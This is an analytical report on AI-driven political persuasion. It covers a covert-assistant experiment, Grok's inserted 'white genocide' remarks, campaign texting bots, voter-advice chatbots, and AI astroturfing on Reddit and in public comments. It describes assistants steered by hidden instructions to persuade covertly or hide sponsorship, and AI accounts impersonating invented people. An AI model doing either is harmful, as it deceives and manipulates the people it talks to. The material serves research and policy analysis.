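| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

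The covert effect was small and may have been zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069 SD. It counts as statistically significant because Velez and colleagues had registered a one-sided test, which can detect movement only in the intended direction. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment, each with a single question about basic income, showed no detectable effect in any week and no sign of a rising trend.

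The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the 40% of the covert group who never met a mention. To estimate the effect on the others, we can divide it by the share who did:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

This is correct only if being in the covert group had no effect on people whose assistant never mentioned basic income, and if the comparison groups' assistants never mentioned it either. The first assumption would fail if, for example, the hidden instruction also changed how the assistant talked about poverty in conversations where basic income didn't come up.

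Velez and colleagues' estimate, 0.068 SD, is higher because they count only people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. They also assume that vaguer mentions had no effect. By either calculation, the people who were reached shifted less than a fifth as much as those who had an open conversation.

The researchers also report that more exposure did not produce more persuasion. They replayed each participant's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would offer. The third with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their views shifted no more than the bottom third's. I think this is weak evidence, because if every conversation had the same tiny effect, the top third would have shifted only about 0.03 SD more than the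 bottom third, which is too little for a study of this size to detect.

### The social media test

A side experiment in the third week of the familiarization period makes it unlikely that the result was weak because the assistant was a poor persuader. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health and to avoid volunteering any harms. It gave the rest a balanced account.

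Attitudes in the first half ended up 0.168 SD more favourable to social media. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.101 SD, and after about nine weeks it had faded to 0.03 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This shows that the platform could persuade people and that an assistant can be persuasive without being open about its aim. It doesn't show that the basic income instruction was a good one. In the social media test, the assistant could argue for the whole conversation and steer web searches towards favourable sources, whereas on basic income it had only a sentence or two. The same models did persuade people about basic income in a separate trial with 1,000 people, where one full conversation moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

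The social media assistant reduced agreement that scientists consider social media harmful by 0.19 SD, but support for banning it for children under 16 fell by only 0.045 SD, which could be due to chance. Participants seem to have accepted a more favorable account of the evidence without changing their minds about a ban.

### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots, because one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly had ten times the effect of eight weeks with one that argued covertly. But the gap reflects several differences between the two treatments, and lack of exposure explains only part of it.

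The study's figures allow a rough breakdown of the gap between 0.034 and 0.36 SD. Counting only the people who encountered the argument doubles the covert effect, from 0.034 to 0.068 SD. Recency may double it again. Among participants whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those who encountered it was 0.14 SD. This estimate is shaky, because people who discussed money that day may differ from the others in many ways. The rest of the gap, from 0.14 to 0.36 SD, is presumably because a brief aside persuades less than a sustained argument.

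The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. They cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later when they saw how small the covert effect was, so we don't know how much of the 0.36 SD would have lasted. In the British experiments, about 40% of a chatbot's effect remained after a month. The same rate here would leave 0.14 SD, about four times the effect of the covert weeks instead of ten. Participants' politeness towards the researchers may also have inflated the open figure.

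I think Velez and colleagues are right about the method they tested. A chatbot that waits for a chance to mention a policy will persuade people far less than the survey experiments suggest. However, those experiments may be a fair guide to what happens when somebody chooses to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues also say that a company would need to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect. Their own social media test is evidence against this, because the assistant hid its aim and still persuaded people when they were discussing the relevant subject.

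Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the persuasive power found in studies has not carried over to the real world. This is reasonable evidence against large effects but weak evidence against small covert ones, because an ordinary opinion poll could not detect a shift of one percentage point among the users of one chatbot.

### Grok and the risk of being noticed

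If conversations rarely give a chatbot an opening to discuss politics, the company behind it could have it raise politics anyway. Something like this happened with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions publicly on his social network X. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), Grok kept bringing up an alleged genocide of white South Africans for a few hours on 14 May 2025. Musk had promoted the same claim, which the South African government strongly denies.

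Users noticed almost at once. The Associated Press (2025) reported in *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus ... was ‘unauthorized’* that Grok answered questions about video games and the renaming of a streaming service with remarks about attacks on white farmers. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got an answer about white genocide. The replies had disappeared by the next day. xAI said that an employee had changed Grok's instructions without authorization, and promised to publish the instructions and prevent staff from editing them without review.

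Golbeck suspected that someone had written the answer into the instructions and that it came up far more often than intended. If so, a version that worked as planned, making the same claims only to people who asked about South Africa, would have been much harder to spot and might have continued for months. Nobody measured whether the episode changed any opinions, so it is evidence about detection rather than persuasion.

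The covert assistant was far more careful than Grok, but its users still noticed the persuasion a little. Compared with the control group, they rated it 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on bias. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD on each). For comparison, the open conversation scored 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade than the chat about autumn.

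Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that covert persuasion would drive away a company's customers. It might, but the evidence is only what people said they would do. Neither trust in the assistant nor the number of messages people sent fell detectably. The researchers were paying for ten conversations a week, so the message count would probably not have fallen even if people had lost interest. Participants had also read a consent form that mentioned possible exposure to persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary customers.

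Users who notice that a chatbot is covertly arguing for a position might find it less persuasive, as well as stop using it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) warned some Americans that the chatbot they were about to use might lean towards the party they opposed. The warning made the chatbot less persuasive. If an owner responds to weak results by making a chatbot argue more often, more users may notice, which could cancel some of the gain.

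### Easier routes for a determined owner

Several features of the experiment helped the covert assistant persuade people. Few people have firm views on the topic, the researchers paid participants to keep talking, and the platform nudged them towards economics. I expect the same method would have even less effect on views about abortion or on a contest between two famous candidates.

But other features of the study limited the chatbot's persuasiveness. The instruction was deliberately cautious, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive, as a company could. They also controlled only what the assistant said, and they note that giving it slanted sources might have had a larger effect.

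The most serious objection is that even a small effect could matter with a large enough audience. Suppose that 10 million voters use a chatbot whose owner wants to win a referendum on basic income. If the estimate of 1 percentage point held for all of them, the owner would gain 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close referendum. Unlike a campaign that buys advertisements, the owner would pay almost nothing to reach these voters. But the estimate's confidence interval runs from a loss of 160,000 votes to a gain of 370,000, and ordinary users, who aren't paid to chat, would probably encounter the argument less often. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election, but their experiment doesn't show whether they would.

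An owner could also tilt every political answer slightly instead of pushing a single policy. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes models that add caveats to only one side's arguments, or examine one side more sceptically. Each answer is defensible on its own, and the slant shows only when someone compares many of them. Velez and colleagues reply that a slant across many topics gives outside auditors more chances to find it. That is true if the auditors ask matched questions about both sides, but ordinary users see only their own conversations. Auditors could also miss a chatbot that adjusts its arguments to the user's opinions, as the one in the eight-week study did, unless they posed as users with different views.

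A chatbot has no shortage of openings to persuade when people ask it to help them choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people pick a book to receive. When people used a search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% did. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide the promotion, 40.7% did, and only 14.6% of its users reported noticing any bias.

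The drop from 61.2% to 40.7% supports the view that concealment makes persuasion weaker. But the covert chatbot still nearly doubled the share of people choosing sponsored books after only one conversation. Choosing a book is not much like choosing a government, since few people have loyalties to defend when they pick a book. The closest political equivalent is a voter who asks a chatbot how to vote, in which case the chatbot's owner would not have to wait for a chance to bring up politics.

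Software can also influence people without holding a conversation. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an AI system suggested slanted ways to complete their sentences. Scientific American reports that their attitudes moved towards the system's position and that most did not notice the bias. Warning them about it made no difference. But the researchers had asked them to write about politics, so the experiments, like the chatbot surveys, leave out the first step of persuasion.

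Social media feeds come closer to an answer, because they show political posts to people who have not asked for them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological feed or an algorithmic one. After seven weeks, switching to the algorithm had moved opinions in a conservative direction. The shift persisted when people went back to the chronological feed, according to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026). Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found little effect from switching the algorithm off, which may mean X is unusual, or that removing an algorithm does not undo what it has already done. Either way, an owner who wanted to influence voters covertly would probably do better with the feed than with the chatbot.

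## Campaign texts and chatbot advice in the 2026 US midterms

The covert assistant in the eight-week study had little effect partly because its users rarely gave it a chance to influence them. Chatbots did have that chance in two other kinds of conversation before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Campaigns texted voters and had a chatbot answer anyone who replied, and voters asked general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about the candidates.

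### Texting with a candidate's chatbot

Several small companies sell AI texting to campaigns. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* describes three of them: Convos, Vector Political and Akillion. Convos worked for ten campaigns in 2025. It wanted more than 100 for the midterms and had about half that many by July. It is unclear how many campaigns use AI this way, partly because the companies' clients prefer not to discuss it. Republicans have generally adopted AI faster than Democrats, but some reluctant Democrats have used it too. Ace Parsi, a congressional candidate in West Virginia, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used chatbots to text voters.

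A person usually writes and sends the first message. Convos advises campaigns to keep it to a sentence, an introduction and a question. If the voter replies, the chatbot takes over and answers within about 30 seconds, in any language. It draws on material such as the candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. The voter can text the same number with more questions until the campaign ends.

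Suppose the candidate with the housing law used such a service. A tenant who replied that her rent had gone up would get the candidate's version of the figures, and the campaign would record that she cares about rent. The chatbot would repeat that version to everyone who asked, whether or not the candidate believed it.

The records may be as useful to a campaign as the persuasion. Convos tells its clients which questions and complaints come up most often, which campaigns can use to choose their next messages. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political described the service to NPR as a way to listen to voters on a scale campaigns had never managed before.

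Not all voters had a right to know they were texting a machine. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose it in the first message, and in July New Jersey was considering its own rule. KSL counts 29 states that ban political deepfakes (fabricated images, video or voices) or require a label on them, but those laws don't govern what a chatbot writes about a candidate. *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, in Campaigns & Elections, reports that Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI. Josh Justice, who runs a traditional texting company, thinks a disclaimer helps but defeats the purpose of texting, which began as a way for volunteers to reach voters personally. His company competes with the chatbots, so he has a commercial reason to object as well as an ethical one.

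### About one conversation per hundred texts

The largest deployment with published numbers came before the midterms, in the spring election for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. A political action committee aligned with the Democrats hired Convos to text more than 1 million voters on behalf of Chris Taylor. The texts led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, about one for every hundred voters. Vector Political reported 2.5 million texts and between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations by July, about one for every hundred texts.

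Santalucia also gives a higher figure, saying that 5 to 10% of people respond. The two figures are compatible if most responses don't develop into a conversation. He says that 10 to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, which is 0.5 to 2% of everyone contacted. Chen and colleagues got a similar rate from their advertisements on Meta's platforms, so text messages don't seem to solve the shortage of people willing to talk.

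Taylor won by a large margin, but this is not evidence that the texts worked. Chen and colleagues measured one lasting supporter for every twenty conversations. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would bring in 500 votes. Even this estimate is probably too high, because views of candidates are harder to change than views of policies, and because some people who text back already support the candidate.

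Better technology may not help much if voters dislike political texts. A woman in Cleveland told NPR she received up to five a day and had no idea who was behind them. Jessica Alter, whose organization helps Democratic campaigns with digital marketing, says texting worked until campaigns overused it, but she still thinks it can raise turnout.

### Asking a chatbot whom to vote for

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a New York Times report, describes a Los Angeles voter, Mia Taylor, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude how to fill it in. Claude declined, but became more forthcoming when she asked it to find well-regarded progressive groups and help her vote strategically. She wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the mayoral primary, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman. In Georgia,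 ChatGPT first resisted telling Chris Johnson which candidate for governor was the most libertarian, but suggested Brad Raffensperger when he told it to use the candidates' voting histories.

In both cases the chatbot refused to pick a candidate but applied the voter's own criteria. This distinction is reasonable in principle, because someone who asks which candidate is the most libertarian has already decided what matters, and a good answer saves them some reading. But the answer still depended on which votes the chatbot counted as libertarian. Johnson also said he was not sure that everything it told him was correct.

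Surveys give only a rough idea of how many people did this. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) reports a poll in which 15% of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* cites Rainey Center polling in which around one in five respondents turned to AI tools to learn about politics. Higher Ground Labs invests in campaign technology, so it has an interest in a high number. The 15% also measures plans rather than actual use, and it leaves out people who come across AI by accident. In the same poll, 62% expected to use Google, which often puts an AI summary above its results.

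People who consult chatbots about voting may use them most for the races they know least about. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), voters said they relied on chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. A Baltimore voter interviewed for the New York Times report said he had once spent about 20 hours researching his ballot and now needed one hour.

### Wrong facts and missing candidates

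Tests of the chatbots' answers have found very different error rates. For *AI and Elections* (2026), States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries routine questions about registration, deadlines, polling places and candidates. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none of 402 answers did. But in May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one error. Forum AI also tested Claude, Gemini and Grok, and it drew its questions from the news.

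The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. Registration deadlines are posted on official websites, while a question about a developing campaign may have no settled answer, or one that recently changed. If so, chatbots were more reliable on how to vote than on whom to vote for, though not fully reliable on either. The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

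Chatbots can also mislead voters by leaving candidates out. When States United asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, 88.9% of its lists were incomplete. Arizona, where at least nine people had declared and others were still filing, accounted for much of the problem. In California's primary a few months later, people monitoring the chatbots found that the leading models did well at listing all the candidates, according to Higher Ground Labs. The models did much better when they searched the web. Without a search, some discussed a candidate's 2020 presidential run but left out that person's current run for governor.

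Campaigns have noticed that the material a chatbot finds online determines its answers to voters. Yamil Velez, who led the eight-week study, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots handle easily, such as bullet points. The models monitored in California relied heavily on local non-profit newsrooms, public Facebook posts and the state's page of candidate statements. Only one of the four candidates for governor in the study had submitted anything to that page.

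Putting claims online for chatbots to repeat may be a more effective way for a campaign to use AI than texting voters. A voter discounts a text from a candidate because the candidate obviously wants something, but the same claim may seem neutral when it comes from a chatbot that found it on the candidate's page.

OpenAI referred NPR to its election safeguards, which include monitoring its models for political bias. Anthropic and Google didn't respond to NPR, but Anthropic has said that Claude should help people reach their own conclusions. States United had found that only 39.4% of ChatGPT's answers mentioned a state's official election site. By 20 October, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT was using voting information compiled with election officials and linking to official sources, so the 39.4% figure probably understates how often it pointed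 voters to official sites in November.

### Why asking for advice matters

The covert assistant often couldn't present its argument to users. That problem doesn't arise when a voter uploads a ballot, because the conversation is about the election from the first message. It also takes place shortly before the vote and covers races in which the voter may have no opinion to defend.

The voter is probably also more willing to accept the answer, because they asked for help and expect to use it. A company that wanted to favour a candidate would only have to choose which facts its chatbot includes in the comparison. None of the reports from the midterms shows that a company did this, though it would have been hard to spot.

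Chatbot advice can change votes without anyone intending it. Suppose 15% of voters consult a chatbot and 2% of those (an invented figure) choose a different candidate than they would have after careful research. That would affect 0.3% of all votes. The mistakes would mostly cancel out if they were random, but not if they favoured the same side. A few companies supply most of the advice, so the same mistake could reach many voters. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, describes a different bias in which chatbots tend to mirror the views of whoever is asking.

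Chatbot advice should be compared with what voters would otherwise do, and as Velez notes, few would spend hours in a county clerk's office. If a chatbot stops someone from choosing a school board member by the sound of a name, the change in that person's vote is probably an improvement.

### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

Voters seem to consult chatbots partly because they consider them neutral. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* tested how attacks on that reputation affect a chatbot's ability to persuade. Between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six views that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which was instructed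 to persuade them of the economists' view without inventing evidence.

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups:

- The control group saw a blank waiting screen.
- A second group read that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts, without a mention of either party.
- A third group read that ChatGPT's training material leaned towards the party they opposed.
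- The last group read the same warning, plus facts about political donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It also saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump or with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likelier to dislike.

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the shorter party warning and 0.86 after the longer one. The longer warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and the shorter one by 23%. The share of people who abandoned their view altogether fell from 34.4% in the control group to 22.1% after the longer warning.

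The general warning, which resembles the disclaimers that chatbots already carry, made no detectable difference. People seem to react to learning that a chatbot is on the other side, and much less to learning that it may be wrong. Those who read the longer warning wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't lost interest in the conversation.

The 28% may be an underestimate. The researchers chose people who had just expressed a mistaken view, and some of them would have answered differently the second time even without a conversation, because people's answers vary. No group answered twice without talking to ChatGPT about the subject, so the size of this effect is unknown. If it accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the warning would have cut real persuasion from 1.00 to 0.66, or by 34%. On the other hand, participants read the warning moments before they chatted, and a politician's complaint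 about "woke AI" heard weeks earlier might have less effect.

In this experiment the chatbot argued for the expert consensus, so the warning made people less receptive to accurate claims. A party that tells its supporters that chatbots are biased against them may therefore make them harder to correct as well as harder to mislead. Even with the warning, more than 70% of the chatbot's persuasive effect remained.

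### What the companies allow campaigns to do

OpenAI has the most detailed restrictions. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bars anyone from using its services to produce campaign messages at scale, automate their delivery, decide which voters should receive which message, or run a chatbot that talks to voters on a campaign's behalf. The ban applies even if a person checks each message. Campaigns may use the services for internal research and planning, and to draft speeches that a person will deliver. OpenAI also refused political advertisements in ChatGPT for the midterms.

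A company that ran a candidate's texting service on OpenAI's models would break these rules. It could instead use another supplier's model, or download one and run it itself. ChatGPT answers anyone's questions about a candidate, even though the candidate may not use OpenAI's models to answer voters' questions.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) rules out deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics and misleading information about voting, but counts creating campaign content as a legitimate use. In a test with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, the two models tested responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated attempts to organize a campaign of false personas, the rates were 90% and 94%.

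Other companies had published less by the summer. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026), a comparison from June, found that Google's election page covered deceptive content on its search, advertising and video services but not rules to stop its Gemini chatbot from producing such content. Perplexity prohibited political campaigning. Elon Musk's xAI had no clear election policy, and its chatbot would readily endorse candidates.

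### Persuasion as a safety risk

The largest AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI originally tracked cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, autonomy and persuasion, but it dropped persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would handle persuasion through the rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

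In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements in Europe and California. It lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It sets three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and describes OpenAI's approach to manipulation as "exploratory". The main framework may also change. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, though the reason was a model's hacking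 ability.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better against manipulation than testing beforehand. The British experiments partly support this, because a model's persuasiveness depended heavily on its instructions, and tests before release can't cover every instruction a customer might write. But monitoring customers doesn't correct bias in the company's own chatbot, and it doesn't cover people who have downloaded another company's model. Tests before release can also show how fast an ability is growing. When Anthropic removed its models' safeguards and had them run influence campaigns without human help, only its two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks.

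### Measuring the effect on votes

None of the published figures on texting or chatbot advice shows how anyone voted. The companies count texts and conversations, and the polls count users. The claim that these conversations change votes is based on experiments with paid participants. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* predicted that the most influential uses of AI in the midterms might not become known until 2027 or later.

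An effect of the expected size would be very hard to detect. Suppose researchers had texted a random half of 1 million Wisconsin voters and could somehow see how all of them voted. If 1% of those texted had a conversation, and 5% of that group switched their vote to the candidate, the candidate's support would rise by 0.05 percentage points. Chance alone could make the two halves differ by up to about 0.2 points.

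A better design would assign people to chatbots at random only after they reply. Of 10,000 voters who text back, half could get the persuasive chatbot and the other half a chatbot that only gives voting information. The margin of error would be about 2 points, small enough to detect a 5-point effect on those who replied. Ballots are secret, so the researchers would have to ask people how they voted, and many wouldn't answer. Turnout is easier to measure, since states record who voted, and texting may affect it most. In the British petition experiments, chatbots got signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause.

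Chatbot advice is harder for outside researchers to study, because only the companies know who asked for it and what answers they got. Researchers could still encourage a random group of voters to consult a chatbot before an election and compare their choices with everyone else's. A difference would show that the advice had changed votes. To learn whether it had improved them, the researchers would also need to know what those voters wanted from a candidate before they used the chatbot.

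## AI accounts and letters that pose as citizens

Citizens judge what other citizens think, and officials judge whether a policy has support, partly from what they see, such as the replies under a news story or the crowd at a public meeting. Accounts and letters that pose as citizens distort these judgments, even if their arguments convince nobody. The tiny effect that eight weeks of covert argument had on people's own opinions is therefore a poor measure of this harm.

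### From false accounts to silence

Suppose 1,000 residents each post one comment online about a housing law, 600 in favour and 400 against. An opponent of the law then adds 300 comments against it, each from a different account run by software, with its own name, style and life story. Readers now see 700 comments against the law and 600 for it, so support appears to be 46% instead of 60%.

Some supporters will conclude that they are in the minority and keep quiet to avoid a quarrel. If 100 of them stop commenting, visible support falls to 42%. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this process a spiral of silence, because each person who goes quiet makes the view look rarer to everyone else. Other supporters may pretend to oppose the law, which is called preference falsification. Deleting all 300 false accounts only partly restores visible support, to 56%, and it stays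 there until the silent supporters comment again.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that people adjust their opinions to those of their peers more than to evidence, so an apparent majority can create a real one. They did not measure this effect, and say only that it may happen under some conditions. Readers would have to see the AI accounts' comments, take them for the views of separate people, and care what those people think. Some people may also post more when they feel outnumbered.

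Paying attention to what others think is often sensible, because the average of many independent judgments can be more accurate than an expert's. The benefit depends heavily on independence. If the errors of any two people in a group of n have a correlation of ρ, the group's average is only as reliable as that of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula gives 300 for 300 residents who make up their own minds, because the correlation ρ between their views is 0. If 300 accounts repeat one operator's view, ρ is 1 and the result is 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 lowers the result for 300 people to about 10. A reader who counts the false accounts as 300 opinions is making a reasonable inference from bad data.

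### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in these debates from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers' accounts posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The forum's moderators told users about the experiment on 26 April 2025.

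Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some of the accounts posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers said they had not written any of the comments themselves but had checked each one for harmful content.

The forum's users measure persuasion by awarding a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. The researchers described their results in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The AI comments' reported success rate was three to six times that of human commenters, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*.

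This result is striking because the users were not paid and thought they were arguing with people. But they had asked for counterarguments, which few voters do, and awarding a delta commits them to nothing. Many human commenters write only a quick line, while a model can give every post a full reply. The comparison also doesn't separate the strength of the arguments from the authority of the invented identities. Readers may be persuaded by "As a trauma counsellor, I have seen this" because they believe the counsellor exists.

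The experiment is better evidence that false participants can pass as real ones. According to 404 Media, Reddit's automatic filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts but never stopped the other 13. A less scrupulous operator could have opened more accounts.

The university at first defended publication. It had given the lead researcher a formal warning, but it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university then announced an investigation and said the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers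 secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). The success rate therefore comes from a draft that was never peer reviewed.

The researchers defended the study by saying that the subject is important and that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible. The second point is true of individual users, who may respond differently if they know they are talking to a machine. It doesn't explain why the researchers kept the study from the moderators, who had helped more than a dozen research teams before. The researchers should have asked for permission because the moderators might have refused it. Testing AI arguments also didn't require an account to pose as a rape victim.

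The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. That method is much safer, but it can't show whether people change their minds when they believe the writer is human. So the Zurich study measured something new, but it did so by experimenting on people who had not agreed to take part.

Some of the harm was to the forum itself. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether users would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could do its work if they didn't. Nobody has published data on whether people posted less afterwards. But a user who now suspects that a real trauma counsellor is a program has lost some trust in the forum, whether or not an AI comment ever changed that user's mind.

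### 20,000 emails about water heaters

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set sales targets and charged fees on gas appliances. The district estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

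Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a syndicated Los Angeles Times report, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign.

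The district's staff had doubts about the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several emails that appeared to be from different people came from the same CiviClick address. The shared address is weak evidence of forgery by itself, because a platform may send letters from its own address for people who have agreed to them.

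Staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it. If those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorized letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't, because someone whose name has been misused has more reason to reply than someone who did send a letter. The check shows that some letters were false, but the district says it can't draw a conclusion about the rest.

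The organizers say the letters were genuine. Before the controversy, Klink said in a sponsored Campaigns & Elections article, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, that the aim was "real emails from real voters". CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. At that scale, 20,000 letters would be a response rate of about 4%, which is plausible if sending one took only a click or two. Klink also said that the district amended the rules midway, so the campaign started again and produced three times as many letters. Some people may therefore have written twice, so the letters may have come from far fewer than 20,000 people.

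It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick had not used AI tools in this campaign, though it offers them to clients for personalizing messages. In the sponsored article, he had boasted of personalized messages instead of standard form letters. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club campaigner, doubts his denial. The district examined language patterns and technical data but did not establish that AI had written the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

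Later accounts were less careful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis of a bill the case inspired, describes at least 20,000 emails as "generated by an AI-powered platform". It also quotes a letter in which associations of cities and counties claim that "many" people had told the district's staff they were unaware of the messages, when three had.

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, and Klink, who sells campaigns of this kind, said they made "the ultimate difference". One changed vote would have produced a tie, but the board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting complained about the cost.

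The evidence of forgery is firmer in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a business-backed group called the Common Sense Coalition used a platform called Speak4 to oppose similar rules. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten emails were sent in people's names without their consent, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the Bay Area Council, which organized the coalition, had paid for at least 85 letters and received about $150,000 from the oil company Chevron in the quarter when it campaigned against the rules. The district's staff recommended a one-year delay. Here too, the coalition says it did not use AI, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Los Angeles Times commentary correction*.

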